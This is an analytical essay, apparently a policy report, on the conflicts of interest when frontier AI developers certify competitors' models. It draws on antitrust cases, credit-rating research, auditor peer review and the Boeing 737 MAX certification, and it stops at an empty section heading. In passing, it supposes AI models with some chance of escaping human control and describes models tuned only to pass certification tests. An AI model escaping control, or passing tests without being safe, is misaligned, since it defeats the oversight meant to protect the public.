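Economists call one family of these tactics "raising rivals' costs". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, compares them with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones. The large firm loses money faster than its victims do and can only hope to recover it later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they stay in business, because rivals with higher costs produce less, which lets the firm raise its price or sell more. The paper gives product standards as an example, since a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

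In their model, one dominant firm leads on price, and many small firms produce until the cost of one more unit equals that price. Suppose a new rule raises the small firms' cost of an extra unit by m, and they cut their output. If the dominant firm keeps its own output constant, the price rises by

m × s/(s + d),

where s is the extra output the small firms would supply for each extra dollar of price, and d is the amount by which buyers would cut their purchases. The rule benefits the dominant firm if this price rise is greater than the increase in its own average cost. If buyers can easily do without the product, d is large and the strategy fails.

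A rule could require every AI model to run alongside a safety monitor that costs small developers $4 per customer but costs a large developer only $1, because the large developer designed it for its own systems. If small developers' supply and customers' demand are equally sensitive to price, the price would rise by $2. The large developer would then collect $2 more per customer and pay $1 more, so the rule would increase its profit by $1 per customer.

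A testing fee works differently because a developer pays it once for each model, however many customers the developer has. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed fee gives a small developer no immediate reason to cut output, but it can eliminate the developer's profits. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of two fees on a large and a small developer, each earning $20 per customer before paying for tests.

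| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 million | 1 million |
| Profit before testing | $1,000 million | $20 million |
| Cost per customer of a $15 million fee | $0.30 | $15 |
| Profit after a $15 million fee | $985 million | $5 million |
| Cost per customer of a $30 million fee | $0.60 | $30 |
| Profit after a $30 million fee | $970 million | −$10 million |

A $15 million fee makes both companies poorer and gains the large one nothing. If the fee is $30 million, the small developer must find investors willing to wait for a return or leave the market. If it leaves and half of its customers move to the large developer, they bring in only $10 million, which doesn't cover the large developer's own fee. But if the fee drives out ten such companies, the large developer gains $100 million. It also benefits if the fee discourages new companies from entering.

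If the large developer owns the certifier, the fee for its own model is largely a payment to itself, so it really pays only for the tests, while its competitors' fees become income. It may not need to dominate the market to raise its competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1987) concluded in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that firms without market power in the classical sense can sometimes do this too.

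### Three American lawsuits over safety standards

The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a manufacturer that had used a safety code against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, publishes codes that are formally only advisory. But 46 states had adopted its boiler code, so noncompliant products were hard to sell.

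The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that dropped with the water. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel introduced a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so it can briefly dip below the probe while the overall level is safe, and Hydrolevel added a short delay before the fuel cut off to allow for this. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

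John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who was an executive at a boiler insurer. The conglomerate ITT controlled that insurer and bought M&M within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M executive sent the letter under his own name. As was routine, ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself and treated it as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to consult the subcommittee. An ASME official signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery.

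The reply said that the cutoff must act immediately when the water reached the lowest visible point on the gauge, and that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But the appeals court later pointed out that a probe mounted high enough could allow for the delay and still stop the fuel in time. The letter, which required no test of Hydrolevel's device, was all M&M needed to have its sales staff tell customers that the product did not meet the code.

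Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee. In June ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the original reply and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After an article in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that its officials had all acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the first letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything except the lawsuit for salvage value.

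The letter was part of a longer effort. In November 1973 an M&M executive recommended that the company keep James, citing his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favor of its products. The executive called this a planned strategy and said it had helped M&M win more than 70% of the market.

M&M and the insurer settled for $725,000 and $75,000, which left ASME to face trial alone. ASME argued that it should not be liable because it had neither approved the scheme nor stood to gain from it. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that Hardin had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that people reasonably took his answer as ASME's own. The letter was damaging because it carried ASME's reputation. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for what it had approved, it would do best to stay ignorant of what its volunteers were doing. ASME was also the only party that could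 supervise them all. It had already begun publishing its written answers to questions about its codes, and reviewing them for publication had exposed a few errors.

Three dissenting justices thought the ruling was unfair and possibly harmful. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and they worried it might stop answering them. The trial court had set damages above $7 million, many times what the companies behind the scheme had paid, although the appeals court had ordered a new calculation. The majority left room for honest mistakes and strict judgments, stressing that nobody in this case was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

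Twenty-one years earlier, in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed a heater manufacturer to sue a gas industry association that tested burners and awarded a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that its competitors influenced the tests, that the association improperly denied it the seal, and that two gas distributors then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Court decided only that the lawsuit could proceed, not whether the allegations were true. But the case shows how a voluntary seal can become compulsory in practice if the suppliers of something essential insist on it. Frontier developers depend on computing power in a similar way. If the large cloud companies refused to host uncertified models, a developer without a certificate might have nowhere to run its model. Some of those companies, such as Google, also train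 frontier models.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its widely adopted electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wiring in buildings. To keep out the competing product, producers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel producers had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court denied them the antitrust immunity that companies have when they lobby a legislature. The richest members of an AI standards body could therefore control it even if it had open membership and majority voting.

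Under these rulings, a developer that misuses a safety standard has reason to fear a lawsuit, but the same fear can discourage honest cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. He proposes several ways to reassure AI companies, such as extending a law that limits the liability of qualifying joint research projects to actual damages instead of triple damages. The majority in *Hydrolevel* valued triple damages because they deter abuse. Extending the lower limit to bodies that judge competitors would weaken that deterrent, so the case for it is much stronger for shared research than for certification.

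### When a rival's weak safeguards loosen one's own

Frontier developers have a further reason to judge one another harshly. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly allowed themselves to take competitors' models into account. A company might, for example, relax its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one do little to protect the public.

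The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework covered the case in which another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements in that case, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. OpenAI set tighter conditions. Before relaxing its own safeguards, it would have to "rigorously confirm" what the other developer had done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft said it would consider how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight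 models. Amazon also compared its models with existing tools, but did not specify whether these included competitors' models.

Companies revise these clauses often. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, limited the option to an "extreme emergency", and the company broadened the conditions a year later. Google DeepMind removed one such clause in September 2025. Williams and colleagues describe what the clauses permit and do not report that any company had used them.

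In the decision rule, G includes whatever a company saves by relaxing its safeguards. Suppose a finding against a rival would bring the company only 10 in new customers but would save it 30 in safeguards. Its total gain is 40, and the threshold falls to 6%, as before. However, the company may not get both gains at once. If its verdict forces the rival to withdraw its model, the certifier may win customers, but it loses the excuse for relaxing its own safeguards. If the verdict has no legal force, the dangerous model stays on the market and the excuse remains. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A developer that found an open-weight rival unsafe could get the rival banned from official use and still cite it as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

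A company could overestimate what a rival's model can do or underestimate how well the rival has protected it. Williams and colleagues think both mistakes are likely, because developers struggle to measure even their own models and keep some safeguards secret. They add that bias and competitive pressure could lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

The consequences could also spread beyond the two companies. If several developers have such clauses and trust the same certifier, one mistaken verdict could lead all of them to relax at once. The argument that a second unsafe model adds little risk is also weak for some dangers. A second model would expose more people to harmful medical advice, for example, and two models that each had a 1% chance of escaping human control would together pose roughly twice the risk of one.

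### When a harsh verdict is deserved

A developer that fails its rival's model may be right. In the earlier example, a neutral certifier would also fail a model with a 12% chance of being unsafe, so we cannot infer the developer's motive from the verdict alone. A rule can also be justified even if small companies find it expensive. If a model needs $30 million of testing before anyone can responsibly release it, a developer that cannot raise the money should not release it. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that a cost-raising measure can still benefit consumers if it makes the product more valuable to them. Reliable safety certificates might do that for AI by giving cautious buyers the confidence to use it.

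Competitors also have the strongest motive to find real faults. A company that finds a serious problem in its own model may have to delay a launch, and a commercial evaluator that finds one may annoy its client. A rival loses nothing by looking hard, and its staff know better than almost anyone where such models tend to fail. Even its bias offers some protection, since the certifier with a 6% threshold would stop some dangerous models that a neutral one would let through, though it would also block more safe ones. But because a rival profits from any fault that customers believe in, real or not, its motive is a good reason to let it search for faults but not to let it decide what they mean.

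If the rival publishes its prompts, scoring rules and full transcripts, the accused developer and outside researchers can repeat the test. The developer can also read the accusation on the first day and answer it in public, which makes the accusation much less useful for harming a competitor. Publication would have helped Hydrolevel, which did not receive a copy of ASME's letter until more than nine months after ASME sent it. The letter's flaw was plain to anyone who knew how the device worked, but M&M's sales staff were free to use the letter in the meantime.

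Publication works best for models that are already public and for tests that are safe to share. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model they have no access to, and nobody should publish a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Repeating a test also won't reveal which other tests the developer ran and left out. Outsiders could catch that only if the developer registered its full list of tests before it began. Delays and leaks produce no finding to repeat, so an outsider investigating them would need a dated record of when the certifier received the model, what further tests it asked for and why, and which of its employees saw the results.

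## Leniency toward clients, owners and fellow incumbents: the record of credit rating agencies

A developer that certifies other companies' models may also have reasons to be lenient. A company under review may rent computing power from the certifier, be partly owned by it, or be due to review the certifier's own models next year. In the earlier decision rule, a client whose future business was worth 40 raised the threshold for failing a model from 10% to 14%. Credit rating agencies have faced similar conflicts for half a century. Because borrowers eventually repay or default, economists have estimated how much those conflicts distorted the agencies' ratings.

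### How a bond gets its rating, and who pays

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which has long dominated the business together with Moody's, grades debt from AAA down through AA, A, BBB and lower letters to D, for default. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps, called notches. Many institutions may hold only bonds rated BBB− or above, which the industry calls investment grade, so a single notch at that line can determine whether they may hold a bond.

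A company that wants to borrow (the issuer) gives the agency its accounts and usually some confidential information. Analysts study its assets, debts and repayment record, and a committee decides the rating. The agency publishes the rating for free and revises it if the company's position changes.

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in a 1909 book on railroad bonds, according to Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*. Readers paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge issuers instead, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from passing ratings on. In 2008 S&P charged companies at least $67,500 and, for most transactions,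 up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

The switch changed which customers an agency had to worry about losing. Investors who pay for ratings may leave if the ratings turn out to be wrong, while issuers may leave over a low rating, even an accurate one, because a high rating lowers the interest they have to pay.

Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at the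 time.

Since Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the rise in S&P's ratings. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had been too strict before 1974 and was correcting for it, there is no obvious reason the increases would follow that pattern.

Having investors pay for ratings creates a different bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who want more income but whose rules require good ratings would welcome such upgrades.

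The AI equivalent of the issuer's fee is the fee a developer pays its certifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under several proposals for licensed IVOs, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. If the certifier were itself a frontier developer, this fee would probably be small compared with its other revenue, and the rest of its business with the client would matter more.

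### When a generous rating pays

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model the choice an agency faces. The agency sets a fee, learns privately whether an investment looks good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, so a bad one earns the agency nothing. If the agency calls a bad-looking investment good and it later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. An agency that has seen a bad signal therefore inflates the rating when

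F > a × d × L,

where F is the fee, a is the chance that the agency's signal is accurate, d is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and L is the value of the future profits it would lose if caught.

Suppose an agency's signal about an investment is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, and the agency would lose $10 million in future profits if caught inflating a rating. The expected loss from inflating a bad investment's rating is $1.8 million, so a $1 million fee would not be enough to make it worthwhile. In a boom, when only 5% of bad investments default, the expected loss drops to $450,000 and the same fee is enough. The model also predicts more rating inflation for issuers that bring an agency a lot of business, and when many investors take ratings at face value.

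For an AI certifier, F would include all the business an unhappy client might take elsewhere. The chance of exposure, d, could be very low, because a dangerous fault may sit in a model for years before anyone triggers it. L is harder to estimate. A rating agency that nobody believes has little left to sell, but a developer that lost its credibility as a certifier would still have its models to sell. However, a scandal over certificates might drive away customers who buy those models because they trust the company.

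### Shopping for a rating, and stretching to provide one

Some of the worst rating failures before the 2008 financial crisis involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To create one, a bank pools loans or bonds, many of them backed by mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Income from the pool goes to the top tranche first, so it can deserve an AAA rating even if the loans are mediocre. The rating agency uses a model to estimate how large the AAA tranche can safely be, and the bank wants it as large as possible.

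Banks had free access to the agencies' software and could often predict a rating before they asked for it. They could then redesign the CDO or argue with the analysts. If that failed, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency, a practice called rating shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, who told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The bank brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings it wanted.

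Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data from one of the three major agencies to compare the AAA share that the agency's model allowed with the share it approved for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average the agency added 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of its adjustments were upward. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%, while in the top fifth the adjustment was close to zero.

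Legitimate considerations, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. The agency also departed from its own standard for how rarely AAA debt should default. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have received a BBB rating on average if the agency had followed its model and its standard.

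The agency's discretion evidently made its ratings worse, but these results do not establish that it was seeking fees. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examination of more than two million emails found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang come closer to establishing a motive. They obtained both Moody's and S&P's assumptions for 716 CDOs. When Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7% beyond what its own model allowed. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's went 3.5% beyond its own model. These adjustments also predicted later downgrades.

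Griffin and colleagues call this behavior "catering". Among 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers were only shopping for the most lenient agency, and each agency kept to its standards, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than a CDO with one because it would have met both agencies' standards.

Ratings shopping depends on being able to hide an unwelcome rating. It has much less effect on ordinary corporate bonds in the United States, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public issues whether or not the issuer pays. CDO issuers could prevent unsolicited ratings by withholding information about the asset pool. AI developers have even more control, since nobody can thoroughly test an unreleased model without their permission. A developer could ask several certifiers for a preliminary opinion and publish only the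 most favorable, much as a shipowner can move to a more lenient classification society. A certifier that knew this would be tempted to match its most lenient competitor, as S&P seems to have done.

A developer might also run the certifier's tests privately and adjust its model until it passed, as banks did with the rating software. This is useful if the adjustments make the model safer, but if they improve only its answers to those tests, the certificate is no longer good evidence that the model is safe, even though the certifier has applied its standard honestly.

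### Advice, cloud contracts and other business

Rating agencies also sell advice, for example on how a merger would affect a company's rating. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied these sales in India, where a 2010 rule made agencies disclose what each issuer paid them for such services. When several agencies rated the same issuer in the same year, those that had sold it advice rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than those that had not, and the difference grew with the amount the issuer paid.

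Companies that bought advice from an agency defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, and those that paid more had even higher default rates. If the agencies had given clients higher ratings only because they knew them better, the default rates should have been about the same. Baghai and Becker suspect that advice influenced ratings so strongly because it was profitable and easy to expand or cut back. The agencies sold it through separate subsidiaries, but this evidently did not remove the problem.

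Cloud contracts are the closest parallel in AI, and they are far larger than any plausible testing fee. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to expand its use of Google's AI chips to as many as a million, a deal the companies valued at tens of billions of dollars. If Google helped certify Anthropic's models, a verdict that delayed a launch might also reduce the amount of computing power Anthropic bought. Anthropic would not need to make any threats, because Google's staff would already know it was a customer.

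A client's influence over its supplier depends on how easily the client could leave and how easily the supplier could replace it. A developer that has built its systems around one company's chips would find it expensive to switch. When computing power is scarce, the cloud company can also sell any capacity the developer gives up to another client. In the decision rule, R would then be a small part of the contract's value. R would be largest when the client was about to choose a supplier for its next generation of models, so a certifier's leniency could vary with the timing of contracts.

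### When the owner of the rater has other investments

An agency may also favor companies that its shareholders own. In 1984, Security Pacific Bank wanted to buy Duff & Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency. The Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings if the bank bought it, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines Moody's after it became a separate public company in 2000. Its two largest long-term shareholders were Berkshire Hathaway, with an average of 16.4% of the shares, and Davis Selected Advisors, with 6.9%. Both were investment companies with large holdings in businesses that Moody's rated. The study covered 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010 and used S&P's rating of each bond as the benchmark. Moody's rated bonds from the two shareholders'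 important holdings 0.467 notches higher, relative to S&P, than other bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade to one of these bonds, Moody's was 71 days slower. A rating one notch higher saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest.

The favorable treatment grew with the size and duration of the shareholder's investment in the issuer. Moody's had not favored the same issuers before it became a public company, which makes it less likely that the two investors had simply picked sound businesses. Kedia and colleagues also found no signs that Moody's knew something about these companies that S&P had missed. They do not show that either shareholder asked for favors. Moody's managers knew who owned the company and could have learned about the investments from public filings.

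Ownership ties in AI are more direct. Court filings showed in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the for-profit company. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. New funding rounds have since changed the percentages. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all train their own models, so each has competed with, supplied and partly owned at least one other developer. Google and Anthropic are also two of the three companies reportedly planning SAFA.

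A certifier that owns part of a competitor has a reason to pass it and a reason to fail it. Suppose that failing certification would cut Anthropic's value by $10 billion. With a 14% stake, Google would lose $1.4 billion on its shares. If Anthropic's customers then switched to Google's models and brought it more than $1.4 billion in profit, Google would still gain from failing Anthropic. Otherwise it would gain from passing it. The stronger motive could change as the stake or the market changed, so disclosing the stake would alert readers to the conflict but not tell them whether Google was more likely to be too lenient or too harsh. If Google held no shares in a startup, it would have no such loss to offset its motive to fail a competitor.

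### More raters and higher ratings

Competition among certifiers could be a remedy if users prefer the most accurate one. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, the third-largest rating agency. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They examined whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch's share grew more.

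Their ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. When Fitch's share increased by 14 percentage points, which is one standard deviation, about one company in five had a rating one notch higher than expected, or about one in nine with stricter controls for differences between companies. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before, so companies had not simply become harder to judge.

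Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation. In the Bolton model, this makes L smaller, so an agency has less to lose by inflating a rating. The evidence is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the data, correcting for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative because a second rater entered the market.

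The number of certifiers may matter less than who chooses among them. A new certifier can win business by being more lenient if AI developers choose, but it has more reason to compete on accuracy if cautious buyers or a regulator choose. A second certifier also lets outsiders compare assessments, though each further entrant adds less of this benefit.

### Where reputation held, and what the reforms changed

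Rating agencies have long answered that their business depends on their reputation, and some evidence supports this. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. An agency that protects its clients should downgrade them late, after bond prices have fallen. Covitz and Harrison concluded from the timing of the downgrades that concern for reputation outweighed the conflicts. Their data ended in 2002, before the boom in CDOs, and covered corporate borrowers, whose published accounts made it easier for outsiders to notice a bad rating.

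The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model by arguing that higher ratings still went with fewer defaults during the crisis, even among mortgage-related securities. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. If every AAA tranche deserved BBB and every BBB tranche deserved B, the ranking would be correct, but a pension fund limited to AAA debt would unknowingly hold BBB-quality debt. An AI certificate that shows only "pass" is especially exposed to this problem, because its users see no ranking and rely on where the passing threshold is set.

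After the crisis, governments restricted several sources of leniency but still let issuers pay for their own ratings. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three main agencies to agree that issuers would pay them in advance, whatever the rating. In the Bolton model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings, because a bad rating earns the same fee. Issuers could still hide ratings they dislike, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. They warn that advance payment could weaken an agency's incentive to work carefully.

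A 2009 SEC rule bars an agency from rating a product that it helped design. Baghai and Becker question how much this accomplishes, since an issuer can also learn what to change from ordinary feedback during the rating process. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed agencies to more lawsuits, introduced annual SEC inspections and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

The European Union went further on ownership, and since 2013 has barred an agency from rating a company if one shareholder owns at least 10% of both. That rule would have covered only part of the problem at Moody's. Kedia and colleagues counted an investment as important if it made up at least 0.25% of the shareholder's portfolio, which may be a very small share of a large company. Applied to AI, the same rule would have stopped a certifier at least 10% owned by Google from judging Anthropic in early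 2025, but it would not have covered Google's cloud contract with Anthropic.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that Dodd-Frank made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings after the law passed, and their downgrades became less informative, apparently because the agencies were protecting themselves. The results for government debt are more encouraging. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

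Liability could have a similar effect on an AI certifier. If people can sue the certifier for passing a dangerous model but not for failing a safe one, it has a reason to fail models in doubtful cases. That might usefully offset its leniency toward a client, but it would add to its existing bias against a competitor.

### Accounting firms that reviewed one another

Companies can also be lenient with one another when no fee or investment is involved, because each expects the other to review it later. Until 2002, American accounting firms that audited public companies policed themselves partly through peer review. Every three years, another firm examined each firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. The five largest firms generally reviewed one another, since few others could have handled the work.

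In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche completed a review of Arthur Andersen and concluded that Andersen's controls gave reasonable assurance that it was meeting professional standards. Andersen announced the result on January 2, 2002. Enron, a client whose accounts Andersen had approved for years, had gone bankrupt a month earlier after admitting that it had overstated its profits. On January 10, Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost ceased to exist.

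Deloitte's conclusion may have been right on the evidence it examined. Peer reviewers looked at a firm's general procedures and only some of its audits, so they could miss a disastrous audit at a firm with sound procedures. But there had been a warning before Enron, in June 2001, when Andersen paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over misleading audits of another client, Waste Management. We cannot tell from the favorable report alone whether Deloitte held back because other large firms would soon be reviewing it. Critics noted that none of the largest firms had ever failed a review. In 2002 Congress replaced the peer review system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest firms every year and may have only two accountants among its five members.

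Frontier AI has even fewer potential reviewers than accounting had. Elon Musk's proposal that American and Chinese labs review each other's models would put each lab in Deloitte's position. Suppose that failing another developer's model makes that developer 10 percentage points more likely to fail the reviewer's next one, and that this failure would cost the reviewer $500 million. Failing the other developer's model then has an expected cost of $50 million, even if the two companies do no business together.

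Rotating the reviewers would only partly help. If Google reviewed OpenAI, OpenAI reviewed Anthropic, and Anthropic reviewed Google, none could retaliate directly against its reviewer. But all three would still lose if the public came to think leading models were unsafe, and all three might gain from a standard that their own models could easily meet. If two developers reviewed each other, the reviews could also be too harsh, since a developer that received an unfairly harsh review might retaliate with another.

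### Where the comparison with rating agencies fails

Moody's did not issue the corporate bonds that it rated, so a low rating for a manufacturer did not lead investors to buy a Moody's bond instead. The studies of rating agencies therefore offer much evidence about leniency but almost none about how leniency combines with a motive to hurt a competitor. Their effect sizes may also transfer poorly to safety certification, because a fraction of a notch on a scale of about 20 steps has no exact equivalent in a pass-or-fail verdict.

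Credit ratings can also be tested against later defaults, a check that AI certificates lack. Becker and Milbourn drew on about 1.1 million bond ratings, and around 1% of the companies in their sample defaulted within three years. Developers release only a few frontier models a year, and there is no agreed equivalent of a default. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the founders of a company that insures AI systems said that insurers lack the records of past losses needed to price the risk.

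Even a large bias would be hard to detect in such conditions. Suppose a certifier passes ten models a year, and 2% of honestly certified models later cause serious harm. If leniency doubled that rate, about four of the 100 models certified over a decade would cause serious harm instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the harm might also take longer than a decade to appear, or be too severe to serve as a lesson for next time.

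Several of the best rating studies, however, detected favoritism by comparing different agencies' ratings of the same bond or issuer, without relying on defaults. Researchers could study AI certifiers the same way if two certifiers with different commercial ties regularly judged the same models against the same standard and published their verdicts.

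## Certifying one's own products: aircraft makers and AI developers

Aircraft makers, unlike rating agencies, routinely judge their own products, with the government's permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees make many of the official findings that an airliner meets the safety rules, an arrangement called delegation. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Several official investigations then reconstructed how Boeing and the FAA had approved the software involved, and their reports make this one of the best-documented cases of self-certification in any industry.

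### Who approves an airliner

A new airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design. The manufacturer proposes a plan for proving that the design meets each rule, then carries out the tests and analyses. Regulators call this "showing" compliance. Someone acting for the government must then agree that the design complies, which is called "finding" compliance. The manufacturer always does the showing, and when the FAA delegates the work, the manufacturer's employees can do much of the finding too.

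Until the 2000s the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a company, which then picks the people who act for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees, then known as authorized representatives, made findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid, promoted and supervised them.

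FAA rules required Boeing to protect these employees from undue pressure, but Boeing's own procedures limited their contact with the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that representatives had to try to solve problems inside Boeing first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a method the agency had already documented, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

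The FAA decides which certification work to delegate to a manufacturer, oversees the company unit that does it, and makes the final decision on the type certificate. It was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation on this scale was not unusual, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

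Regulators delegate certification work mainly because they lack the staff and knowledge to do it all themselves. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programs. Some were new engineers with little certification experience. The people who know most about how a system might fail are often its designers, who work for the manufacturer. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons.

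### How one piece of software won approval

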